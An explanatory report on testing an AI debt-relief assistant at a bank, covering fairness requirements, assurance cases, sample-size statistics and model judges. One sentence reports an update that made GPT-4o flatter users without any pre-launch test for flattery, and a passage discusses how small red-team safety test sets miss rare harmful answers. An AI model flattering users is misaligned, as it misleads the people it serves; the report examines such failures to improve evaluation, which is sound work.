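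The consequences can reach customers. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The sum was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached far more people, and none of the tests required before its launch measured flattery.

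Missing evidence probably matters most when a mistake could seriously harm a customer and a cautious person has the power to say no. In *The Mills Review*, its July 2026 report on AI in retail finance, the FCA found that firms had begun to use AI for specific tasks, mostly with people still involved. Firms may be letting low-risk uses through on little evidence and hesitating over riskier ones, but the finding would also fit a simpler explanation, that low-risk uses are cheaper and easier to build.

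### Would better evidence change the decision?

The first of the three claims, that many pilots do not reach production, is well supported, although nobody knows how many of those pilots had succeeded technically. The second has some support from the regulated firms that spoke to the Bank of England, but data, skills and integration feature more prominently in the surveys. The third is much harder to judge from surveys and consultations because they do not compare what approvers decide with and without better evidence.

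There are reasons to doubt that missing evidence keeps AI out of production. MIT NANDA found that referrals and existing relationships were better predictors of which AI tools companies adopted than the tools' features were. One respondent told the FCA that firms are "often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". The bank's committee might care less about a careful trial than about whether a rival already uses a similar assistant. And if its members expect near-perfection, an accurately measured failure rate of 4% will give them a stronger reason to refuse.

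Evidence would still help a manager who fears personal liability to show that they took reasonable steps. It might also reassure a committee that has been imagining the worst case by showing how rarely that happens.

A randomised study could test whether missing evidence keeps AI out of production. Researchers would recruit firms whose pilots had worked technically and were awaiting approval, and an independent team would measure how each system behaved in a small live trial. Half of the approvers, chosen at random, would see the results before deciding, and the rest would see them afterwards. The researchers would have to report any serious harm immediately, whichever group the firm was in.

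Good evidence ought to stop bad systems as well as release good ones, so the study should not just count total approvals. If evidence matters, approvers who see the results should accept more of the systems that did well, and fewer of those that did badly, than approvers who do not. The researchers would need about 160 systems that did well in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in approvals of such systems from 30% to 45%. The FCA planned only five to ten firms for each round of its live testing programme, and those firms applied to join, so the programme alone is not enough to test this.

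A cheaper experiment would send several hundred risk officers the same fictional application to deploy a debt assistant. Some would see only laboratory scores, and others would also see results from real conversations. The researchers could separately vary whether the application included an agreed pass mark, and whether it mentioned that another bank already used the system. This would show which kind of information most affects the officers' decisions, although approving a fictional assistant is easier than signing off on a real one.

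Before the trial begins, the bank can ask each member of its committee to write down a result that would lead them to approve the assistant and one that would lead them to reject it. If a member cannot name any result that would persuade them to approve it, the bank should find out what else is worrying them before paying for more tests.

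## How can a principle be turned into a test?

Members of the bank's committee can name a result that would change their minds only if the bank has decided what to measure, and "treat customers fairly" doesn't settle that. To turn the principle into a test, the bank has to make seven decisions:

1. what the principle means in this use
2. what specific requirement follows from it
3. how to define the quality that the requirement mentions
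4. which indicators, or observable signs, show that quality
5. which customers and conversations the test should represent
6. what result is good enough
7. what the bank will do if the result falls short

Much of this method comes from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed concepts such as ideology and media bias. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a framework from political science to generative AI. The framework has four levels: a broad idea with many meanings, an explicit definition of it, the tools that measure it (such as guidelines for marking replies), and the measurements.

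Separating the definition from the tools lets more people take part. A debt charity can object that the bank's definition of fairness ignores people with mental illness, without reading any code. Teams that skip the definition leave it to whoever does the marking. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes. The tests' definitions of a stereotype were so loose that crowdworkers had to rely on their own, which may have differed on whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

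Wallach and colleagues support their proposed framework with examples, but they did not test whether teams that use it build better tests. The framework also does not cover what happens after measurement, so the bank needs other guidance on what result to accept and what to do about a bad one.

### What does "fairly" mean here?

Fairness has conflicting readings, which makes it what *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls an "essentially contested" concept. Suppose two customers each owe £600 and can't make the next payment, and one has just left hospital. Fairness could mean making both the same offer, because they owe the same amount. It could mean serving both equally well, even if the right answer differs between them. Or it could mean giving the customer who has been in hospital extra help, such as a call from a member of staff.

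Regulation narrows the choice but does not settle it. *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reports that the FCA's chief executive reaffirmed in December 2025 that the regulator would not introduce AI-specific rules. The bank therefore has to work out what the Consumer Duty's "good outcomes" mean for a chat about arrears.

It might choose equally good service and apply it to information on payment relief, such as payment holidays and lower instalments. A customer who gets wrong information about these might hand over money they need for rent. The requirement could then be:

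*Customers who disclose a vulnerability get correct information on payment relief as often as other customers do, within three percentage points.*

An assistant could meet this requirement while still misinforming 40% of each group. The bank should therefore add a minimum, for example that at least 95% of each group get correct information. If the bank believes vulnerable customers deserve extra help, it needs a separate requirement for that.

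### What counts as correct information?

If "correct" only meant that the assistant said nothing false, "you may have some options" would pass. A better definition is that customers learn about all the relief open to them under the bank's current policy, with accurate conditions, in time to use it. This suggests four indicators:

- The assistant names every form of relief open to this customer.
- It states the conditions accurately.
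- It explains how to apply.
- It does all this before the customer agrees to a repayment.

The bank also has to decide how to combine the indicators. If the assistant meets each of the four in 98% of conversations and the failures are independent, the average score is 98%, but the assistant meets all four in only about 92% of conversations (0.98⁴), which is below the 95% minimum. The bank should count a conversation as correct only if it meets all four, because a customer who hears about a payment holiday too late may get no benefit from it.

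An indicator can also look sensible but measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, measured monthly income by adding up the wages paid into a claimant's account in a one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The bank would repeat this mistake if it used the same method to decide which relief a customer could get, then marked the assistant's answers against those decisions.

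Next, the bank needs people to mark conversations. Debt advisers know the rules, while people who have been in arrears may be better at noticing a confusing explanation. Both groups need written guidelines with examples of replies that pass and fail. Two people should mark some of the same conversations, because frequent disagreement suggests the guidelines are unclear.

A model judge could mark many more conversations, but someone would have to check its marks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which examines language models as judges, distinguishes reliability (whether scores stay stable over time) from validity, so a judge that gives the same wrong mark every time is reliable without being valid.

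### Which customers should the test represent?

The requirement concerns customers who might need payment relief, so the bank could define the population as all of a month's conversations in which a customer in arrears says they can't make a payment. Suppose there are 20,000 of these, and the customer discloses a vulnerability in 5,000. Staff can draw one random sample from those 5,000 and another from the remaining 15,000, then compare the results.

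Staff first have to sort the conversations into groups. Software that searches for words like "depression" would miss a customer who writes "I've not been myself since Mum died" and put them in the comparison group. If the assistant also misunderstands such customers, misplacing them would lower the comparison group's score and make the gap between the groups look smaller. Staff should therefore read some of the comparison group's conversations to see how many disclosures the software missed.

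The groups may also be too broad. Suppose that, of the 5,000 vulnerable customers, 500 mention a mental illness and get correct information only 70% of the time, while the other 4,500 get it 98% of the time. The overall figure for vulnerable customers is 95.2%. If customers without a disclosed vulnerability get correct information 97% of the time, the assistant passes on both the gap and the minimum, even though it misinforms 150 people with a mental illness every month. The bank should decide before the test which smaller groups to report separately.

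Before launch, the bank has no live conversations to sample. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two ways to test for bias. Parity testing compares results between groups, as the bank's requirement does. Perturbation testing changes one detail that should not affect the result, such as the sex on a CV, and checks whether it does.

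The bank could write each test conversation twice, with and without a mention of a recent hospital stay. It would have to adapt the usual method, which treats any significant change in the result as a sign of bias, because an illness might entitle the customer to more relief, and then the reply should change. Staff would need to set a correct answer for each version and compare how often the assistant got each version right.

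### What result is good enough, and what happens if the assistant falls short?

IMDA recommends setting the threshold before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. An organisation may still revise the threshold later if it can justify the change, for example because it has added a safeguard that catches some of the errors.

For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a limit that allows no exceptions. For example, an app should produce no harmful replies about self-harm in a benchmark test. Even a perfect score would only show that the developer had dealt with the known cases. Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the app with human staff, similar apps or its own previous version.

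Thresholds borrowed from elsewhere can be badly wrong. One company in IMDA's guidance tested its hiring tool with the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a possible sign of bias if it is less than 80% of the reference group's. If the bank used this rule, its assistant could pass while giving correct information to 97% of other customers and only 78% of vulnerable ones.

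The bank can make a better choice by working out how each limit would affect customers. With 5,000 vulnerable customers a month, a gap of three percentage points means that 150 more of them get wrong information than if the assistant served them as well as everyone else. A one-point gap means 50 more. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue that the standard of evidence should depend on how much is at stake and which mistake would be worse. Here, the bank could mistakenly leave a faulty assistant running, or withdraw a good one and make customers wait for staff.

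The bank should also write down who will act on a bad result. It might decide that, if the gap exceeds three points or either group falls below 95%, the head of collections has one working day to move customers who disclose a vulnerability from the assistant to staff. The assistant would handle such conversations again only after passing a new test.

Suppose the results are 97% for other customers and 92% for vulnerable ones, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The assistant fails on both counts, and nobody has to debate what to do next. But sending customers to staff helps only if staff do better, so the bank should mark a sample of staff conversations in the same way before adopting this rule.

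### When fairness measures conflict

The bank's requirement is relatively simple because every customer benefits from correct information. Harder conflicts arise when a system sorts people. Suppose the bank adds a feature that flags customers for a call from a hardship specialist. In both groups, it flags 80% of the customers who need a call and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

| | Disclosed a vulnerability | Other customers |
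|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need a call | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 67% |

The feature makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable for customers who have not disclosed a vulnerability. Specialists who notice this may start to take those customers less seriously. The bank could tune the feature so that it wrongly flagged only 20 of them and still found the 160 who needed a call. Then 89% of flags would be correct in both groups. But customers who didn't need a call would have a 10% chance of getting one if they had disclosed a vulnerability and a 2.5% chance if they had not.

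Better engineering can shrink this conflict but rarely remove it. Let p be the share of a group that needs a call, t the share of those people whom the feature flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If two groups have the same t and f but different p, the result must also differ between them, unless the feature never flags anyone wrongly or never finds anyone who needs a call.

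The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software used in the American justice system to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Angwin and others found that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute was about values, although it looked mathematical, and that the mathematics made it harder for the people affected to take part. Even if the two sides had agreed on a measure, there would still have been a problem with the data. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so any bias in whom the police arrest affects which scores count as correct.

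When fairness measures conflict, the bank can still give good reasons for preferring one, so fairness testing need not be arbitrary. IMDA suggests asking which kind of mistake matters more, and whether a person will review the system's output. A missed call could lead to someone losing their home, while an unnecessary one takes ten minutes. The bank should therefore make sure that the feature finds the same share of the customers who need a call in both groups. It should publish the other figures too, so that people who disagree with this choice can see its disadvantages.

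### Robustness and accountability

The same steps work for other principles, although a test of accountability mainly examines the bank's staff rather than the assistant.

| Step | Robustness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning in this use | Untidy or persistent messages don't lead to worse answers | Somebody finds and corrects the assistant's mistakes |
| Requirement | Rewording a message without changing its facts rarely changes the relief offered, and no plan falls outside the bank's limits | When a customer reports wrong information, a named manager decides what to do and the customer gets a correction within five working days |
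| Quality to define | Same facts, same relief | A correction that repairs the harm, such as a refunded fee |
| Indicators | Whether the relief offered changes; whether a plan breaks a limit | Time to a decision; whether the correction was right |
| Test population | Realistic messages, each in several versions, and customers who argue | All reports in a quarter, plus some planted by the bank's auditors |
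| Threshold | Changes in at most 2% of cases; no plans outside the limits | At least 95% corrected on time |
| If the bank misses it | Engineers restore the previous version | The bank accepts no new uses of the assistant until it has cleared the backlog |

The planted reports matter because a bank that ignores complaints might also fail to record them, which would make its figures look good. They also test whether the named manager can correct a mistake, since a manager may be named on every document and still be unable to order a refund or change the assistant.

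### What do existing frameworks leave out?

Singapore's AI Verify is one of the most developed attempts to make principles checkable. For each of its 11 principles, it sets out the desired outcomes, the steps a company should take, and the evidence that the company took them. The scheme's official web page, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, lists 106 checks, including 14 on accountability and six on fairness.

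Many of these checks require records of controls. In *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, the evidence for accountability includes documents showing that the company has set up a governance committee and a procedure for shutting down a system. An auditor could confirm that these documents exist without learning whether anyone had corrected a mistake.

The framework's fairness checks go further for "traditional AI", such as a model that predicts who will repay a loan. The owner chooses a fairness measure, then compares error rates between groups. For generative AI, the corresponding technical test uses prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, such as toxic remarks about a group. The bank's assistant could do well on this test even if it regularly gave vulnerable customers the wrong information. Under the framework, owners of both kinds of system should monitor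 fairness measures over time, but there is much less guidance on choosing a measure for generative AI.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the AI Verify toolkit could not test generative AI and did not set a pass or fail mark. The foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, and its software for IMDA's newer guidance now grades an app from A to E. The bank would still have to decide whether a B was good enough for people in arrears.

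IMDA's guidance comes closest to the full method, because it connects risks to tests and tests to thresholds. It has no ready-made benchmark for bias in decisions, on the grounds that each use has its own definition of fairness. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest choices to the company. The guidance also focuses on testing before launch. The British government's testing framework is similarly flexible. According to *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), the framework has 11 principles and reflects the view that there is no single way to test AI.

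*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translated the EU's AI Act into benchmarks. It derived technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act, matched these to existing tests, and ran the tests on 12 language models. The suite used 27 benchmarks, according to INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that helped to build it.

Some of the translations are convincing. The Act requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with AI, so Guldimann and colleagues asked each model yes/no questions in 74 invented scenarios and counted how often it denied being human. Others replace the original idea with something easier to measure. To test interpretability, or how well users can make sense of a system's output, the researchers checked whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. This is useful to know, but well-matched confidence doesn't necessarily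 help users understand an answer. The researchers acknowledge that the measure misses parts of interpretability.

They also reported what they couldn't test. They found no adequate tool for measuring explainability, and they derived no technical requirements for models from the principle of human oversight, because it concerns the system and the society around it. The Act mentions accountability as a seventh principle but does not define it, so they left it out of the suite.

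Most importantly for the bank, COMPL-AI tested each model in isolation, so its scores, like a vendor's test results, are evidence about only one component of the assistant. The researchers warned that their results had no legal force. In February 2025, LatticeFlow AI, which co-developed the suite, nevertheless announced its results for some of DeepSeek's smaller models under the headline *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025). *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that amendments to the Act published in July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

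Other tests start from the developer's own promises. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents about how the companies' models should behave. A tester can take a statement from one of them, write prompts that make the statement hard to follow, and judge whether the model's replies comply. These statements are often more specific than governance principles, and a developer can hardly call them unreasonable, since it wrote them.

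Such tests could help the bank choose a vendor, for instance by showing how reliably a model follows a business's instructions when a user challenges them. But the documents describe what the developer wants from its model in general, so a model could comply with every line and still give the wrong conditions for the bank's payment holidays. Two careful testers might also disagree about whether a reply complied, because many of the statements need interpretation.

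### How an assurance case connects evidence to a claim

Once the bank has its test results, it still has to explain why they justify its claim about the assistant. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument. Engineers developed the method for safety-critical systems, where a failure can kill people. They break a claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and state the assumptions that connect them.

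For the bank, the main claim might be: "The assistant gives vulnerable customers correct information on payment relief as often as other customers, within three percentage points." A small assurance case for it could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap was under three points last month | Marks for a random sample from each group | The sample is too small |
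| The marks are right | A debt adviser re-marked some of the conversations without seeing the first marks | Both markers used an outdated policy |
| The sample includes the vulnerable customers that the claim covers | Staff searched the comparison group for missed disclosures | Many customers only hinted at a problem |
| The assistant hasn't changed since the test | A log of model versions, instructions and documents | The vendor made an unannounced update |

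The right-hand column is the most useful part. If staff find the software missed one in three disclosures, the bank can't keep the main claim as it stands. It could improve the search and repeat the test, or limit the claim to customers who state their vulnerability plainly. A list of test scores wouldn't show which of these claims had failed.

Srivastava and Sah use two imaginary hospitals to illustrate why the supporting evidence matters. Both use the same diagnostic model and report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it, and monitors it for drift. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision to use the model much better than the second.

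Srivastava and Sah express confidence in a decision as a number between 0 and 1, and recommend acting only when it exceeds a threshold set in advance. They don't prescribe how to calculate the number, so a bank that wrote "0.9" in its assurance case could make a guess look like a measurement. Stating the remaining doubts plainly would be more informative.

An assurance case can also be persuasive and wrong, because the people who write it choose which claims to include and usually want the system approved. The bank should ask someone with no stake in the launch to look for flaws in the case and add rows to the table. That person might point out that nothing in the case shows whether customers understood the information.

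### What can't a test settle?

A measure often becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve their score on it. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American school districts judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, which encouraged the teachers to "teach to the test". At the bank, engineers could make the assistant list every form of relief in every reply, which would score well on the first indicator but give customers too much to read. The assistant could also stop asking about health. Fewer customers would then disclose a vulnerability, and those who still did might be the ones who explain themselves most clearly and are easiest to help.

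The bank can make this harder by tracking how many customers disclose a vulnerability and looking into any sudden fall. It can also phone a few customers each month and ask what they think their options are. Neither precaution fully solves the problem, so the bank should also replace the indicators occasionally.

Some principles are harder to measure. Jacobs and Wallach discuss four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity, and argue that numerical comparisons between groups might capture one or two of them at most. Similarly, no score could show that the assistant had treated someone with dignity, but the bank could count clear breaches, such as replies that call a customer irresponsible. It could also ask people who have been in arrears to read transcripts and describe how the replies would have made them feel. Wallach and colleagues accept that measurement can be qualitative.

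A principle will still cover more than its tests do. If the assistant passes, the bank can say that breaches of the requirements it tested were rare among the customers it studied, but not that it treats customers fairly in every sense. It should also list the parts of the principle that it hasn't tested.

The choice of threshold is a value judgement, and testers shouldn't make it alone. A tester can estimate how many more customers the assistant would misinform under a looser limit, and how many more staff a stricter limit would require. But statistics can't determine how many misinformed customers are acceptable in exchange for lower staffing costs. The risk committee has the authority to decide, although it also has an interest in keeping costs down.

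People who might bear the harm should therefore have a say. AI Verify recommends consulting affected communities about the definition of fairness where feasible, but lists this step only for traditional AI. Consultation has limited value if the organisation can ignore it. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare pilot despite criticism from the recipients it had consulted. Before setting the limit, the bank could give the tester's figures to a debt charity and a group of former customers, and require the committee to answer their objections in writing. The committee might still choose three points, but it would have to explain to both groups why 150 people a month was acceptable.

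## How much testing is enough to justify a decision?

The bank has chosen its requirement and its limit, and now has to decide how many conversations its staff should mark. If each takes ten minutes to mark, 300 conversations take 50 hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours. Respondents to the FCA said the level of testing needed was a key business challenge. The committee can use statistics to calculate how many cases it needs to support a given claim, but it still has to decide which claim would justify a launch.

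### What can a perfect score rule out?

Suppose staff look for one serious failure, telling a customer in arrears that they owe nothing, and find none in 300 test conversations. The assistant may still fail in this way sometimes. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

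(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The result is a 95% upper bound. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

| Clean conversations | Highest rate not ruled out | Bad answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

A small test with no failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when an agent should be free to act without human approval, points out that an agent that has completed ten runs without a failure might be flawless or might still fail about one time in four.

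Many published safety tests are also too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. This model would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a well-known set of 313 harmful requests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers, and the largest test in the review had 2,100 prompts.

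Whether 300 clean conversations are enough depends on what the bank wants to do next. They could justify a trial with 1,000 customers, since even a 1% failure rate would mean about ten bad answers, but not giving the assistant all 200,000 conversations a month, since the same rate would then mean about 2,000 bad answers a month.

A single failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, and 77 if one does. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the bank needs about 300 conversations if none fails, 470 if one does, and 630 if two do.

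If staff check the result after every conversation and stop at the first pass, they give a bad assistant many chances to pass by luck. To avoid this, they could fix the number of conversations in advance. Alternatively, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks the results, though these bounds require somewhat more tests. If engineers change the assistant after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier clean conversations are evidence about the old version.

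### Is 90% accuracy enough?

Firms asked the FCA whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether they need 95%. The bank has to be able to tell a version that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time before it can choose between them.

The usual calculation starts from two risks. The bank might accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good versions (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases for each version is roughly:

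n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For 90% and 95%, the formula gives about 430 conversations per version, and a slightly more exact formula gives 435. Smaller differences need far more conversations, with about 8,200 per version needed to tell 94% from 95%.

The bank can often use fewer messages if it gives both versions the same ones. Some messages are hard for any version, so comparing the versions message by message removes some of the noise. The software described in *evalci* (2026) can account for the shared messages when it calculates how many cases a comparison needs.

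If the bank can run only a fixed number of conversations, it can calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect. If the old version is right 90% of the time, a test with 100 conversations per version could reliably detect an improvement only if the new version was right about 99% of the time. Finding no significant difference in such a small test would be poor evidence that the versions were equally good. Repeating each question can help when a model's answers vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

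The fairness requirement needs its own sample-size calculation. Suppose the assistant gives correct information on payment relief to 97% of vulnerable customers and 97% of others. The bank needs about 400 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below three percentage points, with at most a 5% risk of passing an assistant whose gap is three points. If the assistant's true accuracy is one point lower for vulnerable customers, the bank needs about 1,040 conversations from each group, because the true gap is closer to the limit.

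Whether 90% is good enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the 95% version costs £40,000 a month more to run. Over 200,000 conversations a month, it would prevent 10,000 wrong answers, at £4 each. That is probably too much if a wrong answer merely sends a message to the wrong team and wastes two minutes of somebody's time, but it is well worth paying if a wrong answer makes a customer miss out on a payment holiday.

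It also depends on how well people do the same work. If the bank's staff are right 85% of the time, the 90% version would already be an improvement. If they are right 97% of the time, even the 95% version would add 4,000 wrong answers a month. The bank can find out how often its staff are right only by marking them on the same kinds of conversation, by the same rules.

Alenezi notes that a success rate of 94% can be acceptable in one setting and unusable in another. Acceptable rates can also differ within one assistant. The committee might accept incomplete answers about opening hours in 5% of cases, but want evidence that the assistant wrongly tells customers they owe nothing in no more than one case in 10,000. A single accuracy figure for both would hide the more serious failure.

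### Why 500 conversations can be worth fewer than 100

The calculations so far assume that each conversation provides independent evidence. Suppose staff wrote 50 situations and worded each in ten ways to get their 500 test conversations. If the assistant handles one wording of a bereavement correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so those nine add less information than nine new situations would.

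Statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With ten wordings per cluster and a ρ of 0.5, the 500 conversations provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. If none of them failed, a true failure rate of up to about 3.3% would still be plausible, compared with 0.6% if all 500 were independent.

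When clusters are big, the loss can be large even if results within each cluster are only slightly alike. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, collected 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. Its ρ was 0.066, yet the full set gave only about as much information as 870 independent observations.

Repeating the same tasks many times can also fail to show whether a large difference is real. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. For one model, a change of wording seemed to raise the result by 27.6 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points. Adding new tasks would have helped more than repeating the same ones again.

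Banks will often meet this problem because financial documents come in related groups. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that testers can badly understate their uncertainty if they treat pages from one bank statement, or invoices built on one supplier's template, as independent.

Vendors' reports can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' published results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, so the figures measure different things. A result of 0% also cannot be interpreted without the number of trials. If it came from 20 independent trials, for example, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

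*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that when a reviewer catches the bad cases, a clean run can be evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent. If the bank is considering letting the assistant send payment plans unchecked once a reviewer has approved 600 in a row, it should count the plans that the reviewer rejected or edited, and check some approved plans again.

More test cases reduce the effect of chance, but they don't make an unrepresentative test representative. In an earlier example, the assistant mentioned debt advice in 96% of test conversations but only 85% of real ones, because real customers hinted at their problems more often. With 500 test conversations, the margin of error around 96% is about 1.7 points. With 50,000, it is about 0.2 points, which would make the bank more confident in a figure that is still 11 points too high. Staff would learn more from 200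 conversations that resembled real ones.

### When a task has many steps

An agent that checks a customer's income, reads three accounts, calculates a plan and updates the records has more chances to fail than an assistant that answers one question. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

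An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time. This helps to explain why many teams limit their agents to ten steps or fewer.

pⁿ is not always an upper bound on the success rate, although Alenezi calls it one in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Suppose 1% of customers have corrupted records that make every step fail, and every step succeeds for everyone else. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task, which is higher than pⁿ. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can also do better than the formula predicts. An agent can do worse if the tester measured each step from a clean starting point, because in use each step starts with any problems the previous one left.

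The formula therefore helps show why an agent's scores on individual steps can mislead, but it is a poor substitute for testing the whole task. The bank should run complete cases and check whether the customer ended up with the right plan. It should also record where each case first went wrong, so engineers know which step to fix.

### What if a model does the marking?

A model judge could mark thousands of conversations overnight, but its mistakes affect the result. Suppose the judge flags 6% of the assistant's replies as failures. Staff have checked its work and found that it catches 80% of real failures and correctly clears 96% of good replies, so it wrongly flags the other 4%. The true failure rate is then:

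(flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) ≈ 2.6%

Out of 10,000 replies, about 263 would be real failures, and the judge would catch 210 of them. It would also flag 390 of the 9,737 good replies. Most of its 600 flags would be false alarms because good replies are much more common than bad ones. Over a month, counting flags without correction would give 12,000 failures, when the real number would be about 5,300.

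Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows how to calculate a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge.

That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. Suppose the bank's judge marked 10,000 replies, but staff had checked it against only 100 failures and 100 good replies. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 7.6%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because a judge that wrongly flagged four of 100 good replies might easily have flagged two or seven in a different sample. If staff checked 2,000 good replies instead, the range would narrow to between 1.3% and 3.9%. Lee and colleagues similarly advise devoting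 more human marks to good replies when the judge passes most replies.

But the bank might do better without the judge. If staff marked 2,100 random replies and found 2.6% to be failures, the range would be 1.9% to 3.3%, which is narrower than the range from the judge for the same number of human marks. Staff would also have to read about 3,800 random replies to find 100 failures to check the judge against. They could not use only the failures the judge flagged, because that would leave out every failure it missed.

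Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. For all seven model judges, using human marks alone gave more precise results than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, a model judge did better. Which method is more precise therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and judges have difficulty with rare failures.

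A judge's marks can still add information if the bank combines them with human marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a method that starts from the human marks and gives the judge's marks more weight when the judge is more reliable. If this judge marked all 200,000 conversations, the method would make 2,100 human marks about as informative as 2,800. That gain is worthwhile, but small compared with the number of conversations the judge would have marked.

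The bank may only need to know whether the failure rate is below its limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on real failures into a limit on the judge's flags, then tighten it to allow for uncertainty. If the bank's limit was 3%, the judge should flag about 6.3% of replies from an assistant that fails exactly 3% of the time. With 2,000 good replies and 100 failures marked by people, allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 5.5%. The judge actually flagged 6%, so the bank could not claim to have met its limit, even though its best estimate of the failure rate is 2.6%.

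If the bank cannot measure the judge's error rates precisely, it may still be able to put reasonable bounds on them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such bounds to combine a few human marks with many from the judge.

The bank should also recheck the judge whenever it changes the assistant. The correction still works if failures become more or less common, as long as the judge's own error rates stay the same. But Fiedler found that these rates can differ greatly between the models being judged. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at recognizing Gemma's right and wrong answers than Qwen's, so a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the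 true difference.

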